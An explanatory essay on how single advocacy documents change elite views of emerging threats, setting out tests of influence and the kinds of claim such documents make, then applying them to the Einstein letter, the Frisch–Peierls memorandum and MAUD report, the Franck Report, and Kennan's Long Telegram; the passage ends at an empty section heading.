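# How single strategy documents have changed views of emerging threats, from the atomic bomb to AI

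## What is an advocacy document, and how can its influence be tested?

An advocacy document is a memo, report or essay meant to make decision-makers see a threat differently and act on it. The best-known examples come from the early nuclear age. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington his "Long Telegram" on Soviet behaviour in February 1946. In 1950 Paul Nitze led the drafting of NSC-68, a classified case for greater military strength. Since 2021 researchers, investors and former employees of AI companies have written similar documents about artificial intelligence.

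Histories often credit one such document with a change of policy, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the events around it. People write alarming memos when something alarming is happening, so a war, a weapons test or a budget fight is usually close by and would have moved policy to some extent anyway. Lettow, in *U.S. National Security Strategy*, describes Kennan's writings of 1946 and 1947 as a kind of "Big Bang" that supplied the basic premises of American strategy for decades. But officials in Washington had sent Kennan their questions because Soviet conduct already baffled them, and the Korean War had begun by the time military spending surged after NSC-68. To judge what a memo added, a historian needs to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened if nobody had written it.

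### What an advocate tries to change

Advocates first try to change elite threat perception, which is what officials, legislators, advisers, executives and funders believe about how large, near and deliberate a danger is. If they persuade enough of these people, they also change the strategic consensus, which is the view of a threat and the right response to it that most of the group takes for granted at a given time.

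A memo may change a minister's mind without changing the consensus, if no one else in cabinet agrees with her. The consensus can also shift without any individual changing their mind, as when an election brings in a team that already held the new view. In that case, the memo deserves little credit.

Governments also get warnings from their own intelligence agencies, but in a different sort of document. The most authoritative American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, a judgment about the likely course of events. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the National Intelligence Council produces it after consulting all the agencies. The U.S. Intelligence Community states on its website that it "does not make policy recommendations". *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, bars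 analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy viewpoint. It also requires them to assess plausible alternative explanations, separate their evidence from their assumptions, and attach fixed meanings to words of probability ("likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95).

Advocates work under no such rules and may leave the alternatives out, so readers of an advocacy document have to supply them. This does not make advocates less accurate. Analysts who follow every rule can still be wrong, and the agencies adopted the rules only in 2007, so Cold War estimators worked without them.

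An official strategy also differs because the people who issue it have the authority to carry it out. The U.S. Code section *Annual national security strategy report* requires the president to send Congress a strategy each year, though Lettow notes that presidents since George W. Bush have produced one per four-year term. At its best, such a strategy ranks the country's interests and keeps departments working in the same direction, but Lettow describes the public versions since the Cold War as a cross between a speech and a box-ticking exercise. Official strategy and advocacy can overlap. NSC-68 is part of the history of official strategy, but its drafters also wanted to change their superiors' minds. A document counts as advocacy because of its authors' purpose, even if a government issued it.

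### Four tests of influence

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the document, so a claim of influence has to rest on the evidence that influence would leave. Asking four questions uncovers most of that evidence.

One test is whether named readers said at the time that the document changed their minds. For example, a finance minister might write in her diary, the night she reads a report on engineered viruses, that she will stop blocking the vaccine budget. Evidence is rarely stronger than this, because it shows who changed her mind, when, and about what. Praise is weaker evidence, because people also praise a memo for putting well what they already thought. Memoirs are also weaker, because their writers already know which document became famous.

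One test is whether opinion was already moving before the document appeared. If a panel warns in June of drone attacks on power stations, but parliament doubled the money for guarding them in March, the warning cannot have caused the increase. Some earlier movement is normal, however. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* collects passages from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who described researchers, congressional staff and budget officials trying out ideas on one another for years, over lunch and in circulated papers. Kingdon thought that change in this "policy primeval soup" came less from wholly new ideas than from recombining old ones. A document whose argument appears in an earlier paper may therefore still have been influential, but by speeding up the spread of a view or giving it the form in which people came to hold it, rather than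 by originating it.

One test of a document's influence is whether a focusing event intervened, meaning a sudden event, such as a war or a satellite launch, that draws attention to a problem and makes action possible. If nobody reads a memo on tunnel fires for a year, and then a fire kills thirty commuters and the ministry issues new rules within a month, the fire explains the speed, but the memo may still explain what is in the rules. The event and the document can also work together, because an event gives advocates more effective arguments (Birkland, 2018). In such cases, it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed.

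Did policy follow the document's specific proposals, or only its general direction? Suppose the authors ask for forty patrol ships and a coast guard academy, and the government raises the naval budget and buys submarines. The direction matches, but it would match a dozen other documents equally well, and a frightened government might have gone that way with no document at all. Had the government founded the academy, coincidence would be a much poorer explanation. (Even then it is worth checking whether the coast guard had been circulating a plan for an academy before the authors took it up.)

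A policy can have a clear direction but little detail. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) gives the example of "prevention" policy in Britain. There was much enthusiasm for intervening early in people's lives instead of reacting to problems later, but little discussion of how to do it, so the resulting policy was often too vague to put into practice. An advocate of early intervention could have claimed success with almost nothing concrete to show for it.

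If an event clearly triggered a government's response, but the government copied the document's unusual proposals, the document probably influenced what the government did much more than whether it acted at all.

### Why timing can matter more than content

The theory in Kingdon's book predicts this mixed result. As Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* recounts, it grew out of work on American health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s. Kingdon saw three largely independent "streams" in government. The first is problems competing for attention. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and revise whether or not anyone in power has asked for them. The third is politics: elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups, and the national mood. Major change needs all three to meet, which they do only briefly, in what Kingdon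 called a policy window.

In rough outline, a disaster or a new administration turns officials' attention to a problem. They want to act soon, but a workable proposal takes years to develop, longer than their attention will last. By the time the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". So officials choose an existing proposal that looks feasible and that enough people can accept. Then another problem comes along and the window closes. This favors "policy entrepreneurs", who invest time and reputation in a proposal and, as Kingdon put it, "lie in wait in and around government" for a problem to attach it to.

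If Kingdon's model is right, a document's date can matter more than its quality. Suppose one memo reaches the defence ministry a month before a rival state's missile test, and another with the same text arrives two years after the test, when ministers have moved on to a banking crisis. The model predicts that the early memo has a good chance of influencing policy and the late one very little. It also predicts that a passable plan officials already have will beat an excellent one still in draft. Content still matters, because the plan must be feasible and appeal to what officials already half believe. Even so, good timing is a plausible explanation for why a particular memo succeeded.

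Events do not reliably open policy windows. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) follow the political scientist Thomas Birkland in speaking of *potential* focusing events: sudden, relatively rare events that are harmful or a sign of harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. They are called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly attract attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to open windows, and windows opened after repeated experience of the same problem. So the fact that a war broke out does not prove that a document had no influence. One has to ask whether similar events had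 earlier passed without effect, and whether the document was what had changed in between.

The model has weaknesses that limit how far it should be relied on. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and report the complaint that scholars who use it fail to define and measure its concepts consistently. Circular reasoning is a particular danger, because a historian who infers from a policy change that a window was open cannot then use the window to explain the change. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews two other weaknesses. First, Kingdon explained how issues reach the agenda, but many that do never become policy, so later scholars added a second stage in which vetoes and party bargaining decide the outcome. Second, the streams may be less separate than Kingdon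 supposed. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues on large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", which can promote a problem, offer their own products as the solution and pay for the lobbying. That possibility is worth checking when a document was written in or near an AI company.

### The five kinds of claim

A document can change a government's mind and still be wrong. A single document is often right on some points and badly wrong on others, so it helps to assess its claims separately. An invented memo illustrates the five kinds of claim: a rival state can already build long-range missiles, it will have 500 of them within five years, it plans to use them for blackmail, the home country will have to give way in the next crisis unless it responds, and a shelter programme would remove the danger at a bearable cost.

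The statement that the rival can build the missiles is a capability claim, about what an adversary or a technology can do or will be able to do. Archives or inspectors may eventually settle it. The figure of 500 within five years is a dated forecast. This is the easiest kind of claim to grade if it specifies the outcome and the date, but it is nearly impossible to grade if the author wrote only that something "could" happen. The blackmail plan is an intention claim, about what an adversary, a company or an AI system wants or plans. Checking it requires access to the adversary's own deliberations, which may come decades later or never. The prospect of giving way is a consequence claim, about what will happen if nothing is done. The case for shelters is a remedy claim, which holds that the recommended policy would reduce the danger at acceptable cost.

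Confirming one of these claims does not confirm the rest, though readers tend to believe the rest once they see one confirmed. The rival may have all 500 missiles without planning blackmail, and even if it does plan blackmail, shelters may be a waste of money.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time of writing supports. A claim that later proves wrong was not necessarily inflated, because its author may have reported thin evidence faithfully. An exaggerated claim can also turn out to be right by luck.

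### Warnings that defeat themselves

Consequence claims are especially hard to test because they describe what will happen if nobody acts, and they are written to get somebody to act. The sociologist Robert Merton described the general problem in 1936 as the self-defeating prediction. Warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, an example from Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, helped spur the gains in farm productivity that have since made the famine unlikely. This makes it hard to judge whether the warnings were wrong.

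If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, that is only weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose a reader gives a danger a 50 per cent chance of being real, and thinks that a real danger would certainly strike if nobody acted. The government takes a measure that would stop a real danger nine times out of ten, and years pass without a disaster. That result had a probability of 0.9 if the danger was real and of 1 if it was imaginary, so the reader's estimate should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 per cent. If the government had ignored the warning, the same result would have shown the reader that the danger was imaginary.

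Every year that a predicted disaster does not happen, advocates can claim that their warning prevented it, and sceptics can cite its absence as proof that the warning was foolish.

Claims about a rival's capabilities at the time of writing avoid the problem, because nothing a government does later can change how many missiles the rival had that day. Comparing countries also helps. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, a blog essay, raises the case of the Y2K bug, which many people expected to disable computers on 1 January 2000. If preparation averted a disaster, the countries that prepared least should have suffered most. This check is sensible but imperfect, because a country that did little could still benefit from software that others had repaired.

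Merton later named the reverse case the "self-fulfilling prophecy". A government that arms because a memo predicted a rival's build-up may provoke that build-up, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

### The documents nobody remembers

All of this applies to documents that somebody thought worth studying, which are not a random sample. Few of the many policy ideas in Kingdon's "primeval soup" lasted. Similarly, Ford writes in *Estimative Intelligence* that some intelligence estimates were useful, and even accurate, "but did not find anyone listening".

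Suppose that in one decade two hundred experts write memos about new dangers, and each memo has a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the right official when the government is ready to act. About four will succeed through timing alone. A historian who studies those four may find vivid prose and well-connected authors, and conclude that these qualities influence governments. That conclusion has no support unless the other 196 memos were duller or their authors more obscure, and nobody has read those memos to find out.

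Ignored warnings also sometimes become famous, when a disaster happens and journalists look for whoever predicted it. People therefore remember the warnings that governments heeded and the ignored ones that came true, but forget the ignored ones that were false. Anyone who judges warnings by the remembered cases will overestimate their influence and accuracy. A partial remedy is to compare each famous document with others that made a similar case to the same officials in the same years without success.

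## How did scientists' memoranda start the atomic bomb programmes?

The letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 is the best known of the scientists' warnings about atomic bombs, but it led to little more than a committee and $6,000 for research. Seven months later, two refugee physicists in Britain wrote a much more influential memorandum. It led to an inquiry whose report, in the summer of 1941, persuaded the heads of American wartime science that a bomb was worth building. In June 1945 a third group of scientists correctly predicted a nuclear arms race, but failed to change how the United States used its first bombs.

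### What the Einstein letter asked for

Just before Christmas 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. This process, fission, releases energy and neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that German scientists would be the first to use fission in a weapon. He and Einstein drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939.

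The letter was cautious and did not ask the government to build a bomb. The full text, reproduced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, calls a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but powerful bombs only "conceivable—though much less certain". Einstein asked Roosevelt to appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, secure uranium ore and help university laboratories find money, partly from private donors.

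Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, presented the letter on 11 October, almost six weeks after Germany invaded Poland. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), the president was noncommittal that day but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. The UW iSchool recounts that Roosevelt told Sachs the aim was to "see that the Nazis don't blow us up". An Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October, and in February 1940 the government paid out its first $6,000. The money went towards Szilard and Enrico Fermi's experiments at Columbia University, which aimed at a controlled chain reaction, not an explosion. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" at the time.

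Roosevelt's response matched the letter's specific requests quite closely, which is good evidence that the letter and Sachs's briefing led to the committee, but much weaker evidence that they led to the bomb. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and argues that a similar committee might have formed anyway. He also doubts that the committee was necessary for the bomb, because by early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon.

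In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator. The committee took over the uranium research. But Bush also had to fund radar and anti-submarine weapons, and he wanted evidence that uranium would matter in a war the United States might soon enter, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. In May 1941 its panel told him that a bomb would come at some unknown date, certainly not before 1945. A second review in July predicted no immediate applications. Gosling calls both reports disappointing from Bush's point of view.

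### From Birmingham to Washington

British officials were sceptical too. Early university research gave discouraging results and shrank once the war began, according to Fakley's *The British Mission*, a short account drawn from Britain's official history. Then in March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working at Birmingham University, wrote a memorandum about uranium-235, the light form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. They calculated that if it could be separated from the rest, "about one pound" would be enough for a bomb.

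That made the bomb a practical military question. Frisch and Peierls drew policy conclusions from the physics in the non-technical part of their paper, reprinted in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). They argued that no shelter could protect a population against such a weapon, and that if Germany had one, the best reply would be to threaten it with another. Since production would take months, they thought Britain could not wait for proof of a German bomb before starting. They wanted Britain to start even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, and warned that the weapon might be unsuitable for British use because it would kill large numbers of civilians.

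Officials responded with what Fakley calls "surprising rapidity". They set up a group, soon code-named the MAUD Committee, which commissioned research at four universities and the company Imperial Chemical Industries. By the end of 1940, nothing had contradicted the prediction that a bomb was possible. The committee finished its reports in July 1941. It now put the quantity needed at ten kilograms, and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years and carried by existing aircraft.

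The evidence is strongest for the memorandum's influence on the MAUD Committee. British opinion had been turning away from the bomb, no sudden event in March 1940 explains why it reversed, and the committee set out to test exactly what Frisch and Peierls had proposed. Churchill's decision to go ahead depended less on official documents. The reports went through a ministry, an advisory committee and the Chiefs of Staff, but he had made up his mind before the official recommendations reached him, because of what Fakley describes as a great deal of unofficial lobbying.

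Someone else would probably have made the calculation eventually. Frisch and Peierls noted that all the theoretical data were already in print, and Wellerstein quotes the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote just after the war that discoveries "come along more or less simultaneously" in different countries. But even a year's delay would probably have mattered, because the first bombs were ready only late in the war.

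Getting the British findings to Washington took several attempts. A British mission described the work to American scientists in autumn 1940. Papers then went to Lyman Briggs, chairman of the Uranium Committee, who locked them in his safe without showing them to the rest of the committee. Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the MAUD report by another route in July 1941, within days of the second disappointing American review. In August the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had responded. According to the Nuclear Museum, he learned about the safe and took his case to Lawrence, Conant and Fermi. Gosling gives more weight to the draft and Wellerstein to Oliphant's visit, but Oliphant brought the same conclusions as the draft. Those conclusions strongly influenced Bush, who had spent months looking for a reason to act,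 but had no effect on Briggs.

Conant changed his mind too. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as admitting in September 1941 that he had urged Bush to shelve uranium for the rest of the war. Now that he had seen plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", he thought that if anyone was going to make it, "we must do it first". If the wording is accurate, this is a named reader's account, given at the time, of what persuaded him. He begins the Nuclear Museum's *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965) by saying, "I don't remember anything about it, frankly", so his later recollections are little help in confirming such details.

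On 9 October 1941 Bush summarized the British findings for Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but to come back to him before starting production. A third American review, partly meant to check the MAUD results, reported on 6 November. It was less optimistic than the British about cost and timing but agreed that a bomb was feasible, and Bush sent it to the president on 27 November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. On 18 December Conant told the uranium group that the policy was now an all-out effort, and the group gave Lawrence $400,000. Roosevelt's written "OK" to Bush is dated 19 January 1942.

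Pearl Harbor is an obvious rival explanation, and sources disagree on when the full effort began. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates it to the day before the attack. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, dates the change from research to production to late 1942. The order of events suggests that the MAUD findings won the president's support for a serious attempt and that the attack removed limits on funding. Gosling describes a shift by spring 1942 from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time.

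Lawrence had been campaigning for faster American research since early 1941, when his laboratory identified plutonium, another possible bomb material. His complaints had reached Bush, along with a warning that the British were ahead. So some Americans already wanted a bomb programme before the British MAUD report, which gave them the technical case they lacked. Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if the work had stayed where the Uranium Committee left it. He thinks the date might hardly have changed without Einstein's letter.

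Wellerstein argues that the letter is well known partly because Einstein was famous and partly because the government publicised it. In 1945 officials put copies of it in many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of how the bomb was made. It was harder for others to object to the bomb if Einstein, a famous pacifist, had thought it necessary. The simple story of one letter and one crash programme has lasted, and advocates of a "Manhattan Project" for AI now borrow the programme's name.

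### Which of the claims were right?

*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) gives the size and power of the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan, so most of the technical claims are easy to check.

| Document | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein letter, 1939 | A bomb might be too heavy for aircraft and have to go by boat | Wrong: aircraft dropped both bombs, though the Hiroshima bomb weighed about 9,000 pounds |
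| Frisch–Peierls, 1940 | About a pound of uranium-235 would be enough | Far too low |
| Frisch–Peierls, 1940 | The explosion would equal about 1,000 tons of dynamite | Too low: Hiroshima was about 15,000 tons |
| Frisch–Peierls, 1940 | At best, separating enough uranium would take several months | Far too optimistic |
| MAUD, 1941 | A bomb that aircraft could carry, in about two years | Right about aircraft; it took four years |
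| MAUD, 1941 | Plutonium was not worth pursuing | Wrong: the Nagasaki bomb used it |

The most famous error is Frisch and Peierls's estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis "fundamentally sound". They called the critical size the only uncertainty in their conclusions, said that it rested on unconfirmed theory, and proposed experiments to settle it. Because they were open about this weakness, their error was not threat inflation. Their case also survived the correction, since the bomb still looked practical at MAUD's figure, which was more than twenty times theirs.

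On timing, the American panel that disappointed Bush in May 1941 did better than MAUD. It had said not before 1945, and the first bombs were ready that summer. The MAUD date was wrong by about two years and was part of what made the report persuasive, since it promised a weapon in time for the war. (The comparison is a little unfair to the British, who were estimating a programme that started promptly. The Americans did not begin full production work until more than a year later.)

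Fear of a German bomb motivated both the letter and the memorandum. Einstein had little evidence. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German diplomat was attached to a Berlin institute where researchers were repeating American experiments. Frisch and Peierls admitted they had no information. They thought a German project "quite conceivable", but that perhaps nobody in Germany had realised that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb possible, so they asked for secrecy to avoid giving anyone the idea. Later officials knew little more. In a wartime report held by the National Security Archive, they called enemy progress "substantially unknown" but allowed that Germany might have a head start of up to a year.

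In 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team sent to find out how far German scientists had got, finally dispelled the fear of a German atomic bomb. According to Gosling, Germany was little nearer to an atomic weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. Its scientists had worked on fission, but the government never developed a coherent strategy.

Germany's failure to build a bomb is evidence that the danger was smaller than feared, because the warnings did not cause that failure. An American bomb could have deterred Germany from using its own, but could not have stopped German scientists from making one. Starting the programme may still have been sensible in 1941, when nobody in Washington or London could have known this and underestimating the danger might have lost the war. Einstein judged it by the outcome, saying later that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would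 have never lifted a finger."

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered and weeks before the first test of the American bomb, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a report on what should happen next. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect an American monopoly for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic facts. It argued that cornering the world's uranium would not work either, and that without international control an arms race would be on "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other countries, it estimated, might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even.

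The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years later. Few dated forecasts in the history of advocacy have done so well.

The report mainly recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. It argued that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. The accuracy of its forecast does not prove that a demonstration would have worked. The arms race may well have happened even if Hiroshima had not been bombed. Gosling notes that the Soviet programme was already growing more active as the war ended, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was spying for Moscow.

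Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a critical cover note saying that the report overlooked the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Compton also thought that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Historians are not sure whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

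The report also came late. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had discussed targets on 31 May and recommended use without warning on 1 June. Stimson briefed President Truman on the committee's views on 6 June, five days before the report was finished. The committee's scientific advisers, including Compton, considered a demonstration but concluded on 16 June that no purely technical display would make Japan surrender. The committee agreed on 21 June. Some historians think even May would have been too late. In Burr's summary, Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, while Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin see a real choice between diplomacy and force.

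Better access might have helped less than Franck hoped, because his intended readers had already heard the forecast of an arms race. On 30 September 1944 Bush and Conant had warned Stimson in a memorandum that the United States and Britain could not keep the bomb to themselves, and that inspectors from an international body would be needed to stop countries racing to build their own. Both were insiders whom Stimson trusted, and both sat on the committee that recommended dropping the bomb without warning. Its members could expect an arms race and still put ending the war quickly first, or believe, like Compton, that using the bomb would help to keep the peace later. To change the decision, Franck's group had to overcome these arguments, but most of their report was about the arms race.

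Their advice was also harder to act on than MAUD's. The British had given Bush a weapon, a method and a date when he was free to choose, whereas the plan meant for Stimson's committee was conditional. Franck and colleagues recommended a demonstration if international control looked achievable. If it did not, they advised against even a demonstration, to delay the race, unless the public would refuse to fund further work without one. They said little about how to stage the demonstration, and suggested that any later use against Japan should have the approval of the United Nations and the American public. Officials who wanted to end the war that summer could not easily have turned this into orders.

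Szilard tried again in July with a petition to the president, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The group that had written the Franck Report then turned to the public and formed the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in September 1945. Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973. The *Bulletin* published the Franck Report in May 1946, after the government made Rabinowitch censor parts of it.

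## Did the Long Telegram change American policy toward the Soviet Union?

George Kennan sent his Long Telegram from Moscow on 22 February 1946, and most of Washington's senior officials soon read it. Historians probably credit it with changing a country's foreign policy more often than any other advocacy document. American policy was already hardening when it arrived, but Kennan gave officials an explanation of Soviet hostility and a reason to think they could resist it without going to war.

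### Why Washington asked

On 9 February 1946 Stalin gave a speech blaming wars on capitalism and promising a great expansion of Soviet industry. Many Americans heard it as a declaration of hostility. Kennan, who was running the embassy as chargé d'affaires, thought it routine and sent only a short summary. On 13 February the State Department asked him for a fuller analysis of what to expect from Moscow. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) also attributes the request to the dispute over Iran's Azerbaijan region, where Soviet troops had stayed after the war.

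The telegram's first line refers to the February request, but Kennan later wrote in his memoirs that he was answering the Treasury's question about why Moscow would not join the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. He had dealt with that question in January, though Teaching American History's *The Long Telegram* repeats the memoirs' version. He also remembered sending about eight thousand words, but The National Interest's *Postwar Delusions* gives a count of 5,327.

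### What Kennan argued

Kennan's telegram begins by describing the world as Soviet propaganda presented it, in which hostile capitalist states encircled the Soviet Union and were bound to fight wars. He thought most of this was untrue. He argued that capitalist and socialist countries could live together profitably, and that talk of an attack on the Soviet Union so soon after the defeat of Germany and Japan was "sheerest nonsense".

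Kennan traced Soviet hostility to conditions inside Russia. Its rulers had always felt insecure, first among nomads on an open plain and later beside a more advanced West, whose example threatened their archaic form of government. Marxism gave them an excuse for dictatorship, which Kennan called the "fig leaf of their moral and intellectual respectability". If he was right, American conduct had not caused the hostility, and American concessions could not end it.

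The Long Telegram predicted that Moscow would act on two levels. Officially, it would build up its military industry and try to expand its power when the moment seemed right. For the time being, it would limit those efforts to places such as northern Iran, Turkey and possibly the Danish island of Bornholm. It would stay in the United Nations only while membership was useful. Unofficially, it would work through foreign Communist parties, trade unions, youth leagues and churches to divide Western societies and turn Western governments against one another.

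The last part of the telegram opens with its most alarming passage, which describes "a political force committed fanatically to the belief" that it could reach no permanent settlement with the United States. Kennan then gave reasons for confidence. Unlike Hitler, Soviet leaders did not work to fixed plans or take unnecessary risks. They ignored the "logic of reason" but were "highly sensitive to logic of force", and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, so an opponent that had enough force and made clear it was ready to use it would rarely have to. The Soviet Union was also much weaker than the West, and nobody yet knew whether its system could survive Stalin's death. Kennan was convinced that the United States could solve the problem without a general war.

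Kennan advised the government to study the Soviet Union as calmly as a doctor studies an unruly patient, tell the American public the facts, deal with problems at home, and offer other countries a more attractive future than Moscow could. He also wanted Americans to keep their own methods, because he thought the greatest danger was that they would become like their opponents. He did not mention a budget, an alliance or a list of countries to defend.

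### How it spread, and the "X" article

Senior State Department officials immediately praised the telegram and sent it to missions abroad on 5 March. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, did the most to spread it. According to The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy*, he made it required reading for thousands of senior officers, and *Time* magazine ran an abridged version in April. Kennan came home to teach at the new National War College, and from May 1947 he headed the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff.

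According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, Forrestal asked Kennan in late 1946 for a paper on Marxism and Soviet power, and Kennan delivered it on 31 January 1947. That month Kennan also spoke at a private meeting of the Council on Foreign Relations, and a member of the audience urged the editor of its journal, *Foreign Affairs*, to get an article from him. As a serving official, Kennan could not sign such an article, so in July the journal published *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* by "X", a slightly revised version of the paper he had written for Forrestal. In it, Kennan repeated much of the telegram's analysis and called the remedy "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies".

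Kennan's identity leaked within days. According to American Foreign Relations' *Containment: Kennan's Public Statement of Containment*, readers took the article for official policy, partly because of his job and partly because it seemed to justify a bold recent step, the Truman Doctrine. In March 1947 the president had promised to support "free peoples", beginning with aid to Greece and Turkey. Kennan had written the article before Truman spoke, but the public read it only afterward.

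### Did it change policy?

The historian George Herring, quoted by Dickinson College, writes that the telegram "decisively influenced the origin and nature of the Cold War". The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* counts it among the very few diplomatic cables that changed history. W. Gregory Perett, of George Washington University, argues instead that Kennan's writings "merely lubricated" a movement towards containment that had already begun. *Postwar Delusions* similarly argues that the telegram's busy readers would not have finished such a long cable unless they were already worried about Stalin.

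The dates mostly support the sceptics. The historian Melvyn Leffler notes that in February 1946, before the telegram had circulated widely, the Joint Chiefs of Staff resolved that the United States must not cooperate with Moscow to the point of letting Soviet influence expand. On 28 February James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, warned in a speech that the United States would not stand aloof if others used force in violation of the principles of the United Nations. He had drafted the speech before he read Kennan's telegram, as H. Freeman Matthews, one of the officials behind the request to Moscow, pointed out in a letter on 12 March. Matthews greatly admired the telegram, but expected it to supply the reasoning for a policy the administration had already begun.

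The Iran crisis focused attention on the Soviet Union at almost the same time as the telegram. The wartime allies had agreed to withdraw their troops from Iran by 2 March 1946, but the Soviet troops stayed. Byrnes protested, the government sent the battleship *Missouri* to the eastern Mediterranean, and Truman told a diplomat, "We may be at war with the Soviet Union over Iran." On 25 March Kennan reported that Moscow had agreed to leave. The historian C. Ben Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment* (1976), reasons that if the telegram was as influential as its readers believed, it must have affected this response. This is an inference, and the missed deadline would probably have brought a protest anyway. The United States had already encouraged Iran to complain to the United Nations in January, a month before Kennan wrote the telegram.

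Kennan had already made much of the same argument in long memoranda on Russian insecurity and expansion in September 1944 and May 1945, the second of which also called for Western firmness. They had so little effect that in January 1946 he was again planning to resign. The Long Telegram probably fared better mainly because officials in Washington were readier to listen. They had already responded well to one of his dispatches, on the Middle East, in October 1945. But the content had also changed in one respect. In 1944 Kennan had described Stalin as a nationalist with little interest in Communist dogma, whereas in 1946 he stressed ideology and Moscow's network of foreign parties. Wright thinks this exaggerated the Communist side of the problem and invited overreaction.

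Even if officials would have become tougher on Moscow without Kennan, their policy might have been different. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War* notes that some Americans still hoped for cooperation with Moscow, while others wanted to roll back Soviet power. Kennan argued for a long contest that the United States could win without a major war. Benjamin Cohen, then counselor of the State Department, recalled that the telegram "certainly directly and indirectly" influenced thinking there, but said it was hard to tell which decisions it had affected.

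The telegram's clearest link to a specific policy is to the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe. The telegram made Kennan's name in Washington, and by May 1947 he was in charge of planning for what became the Marshall Plan. His staff's report of 23 May recommended that the aid should combat "not communism, but the economic maladjustment" that made Europe vulnerable to it. This closely follows the telegram's advice to offer tired and frightened Europeans a better future. Western Europe's economic crisis would have forced some American response anyway, but Kennan helped to decide its form.

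### Two reports from September 1946

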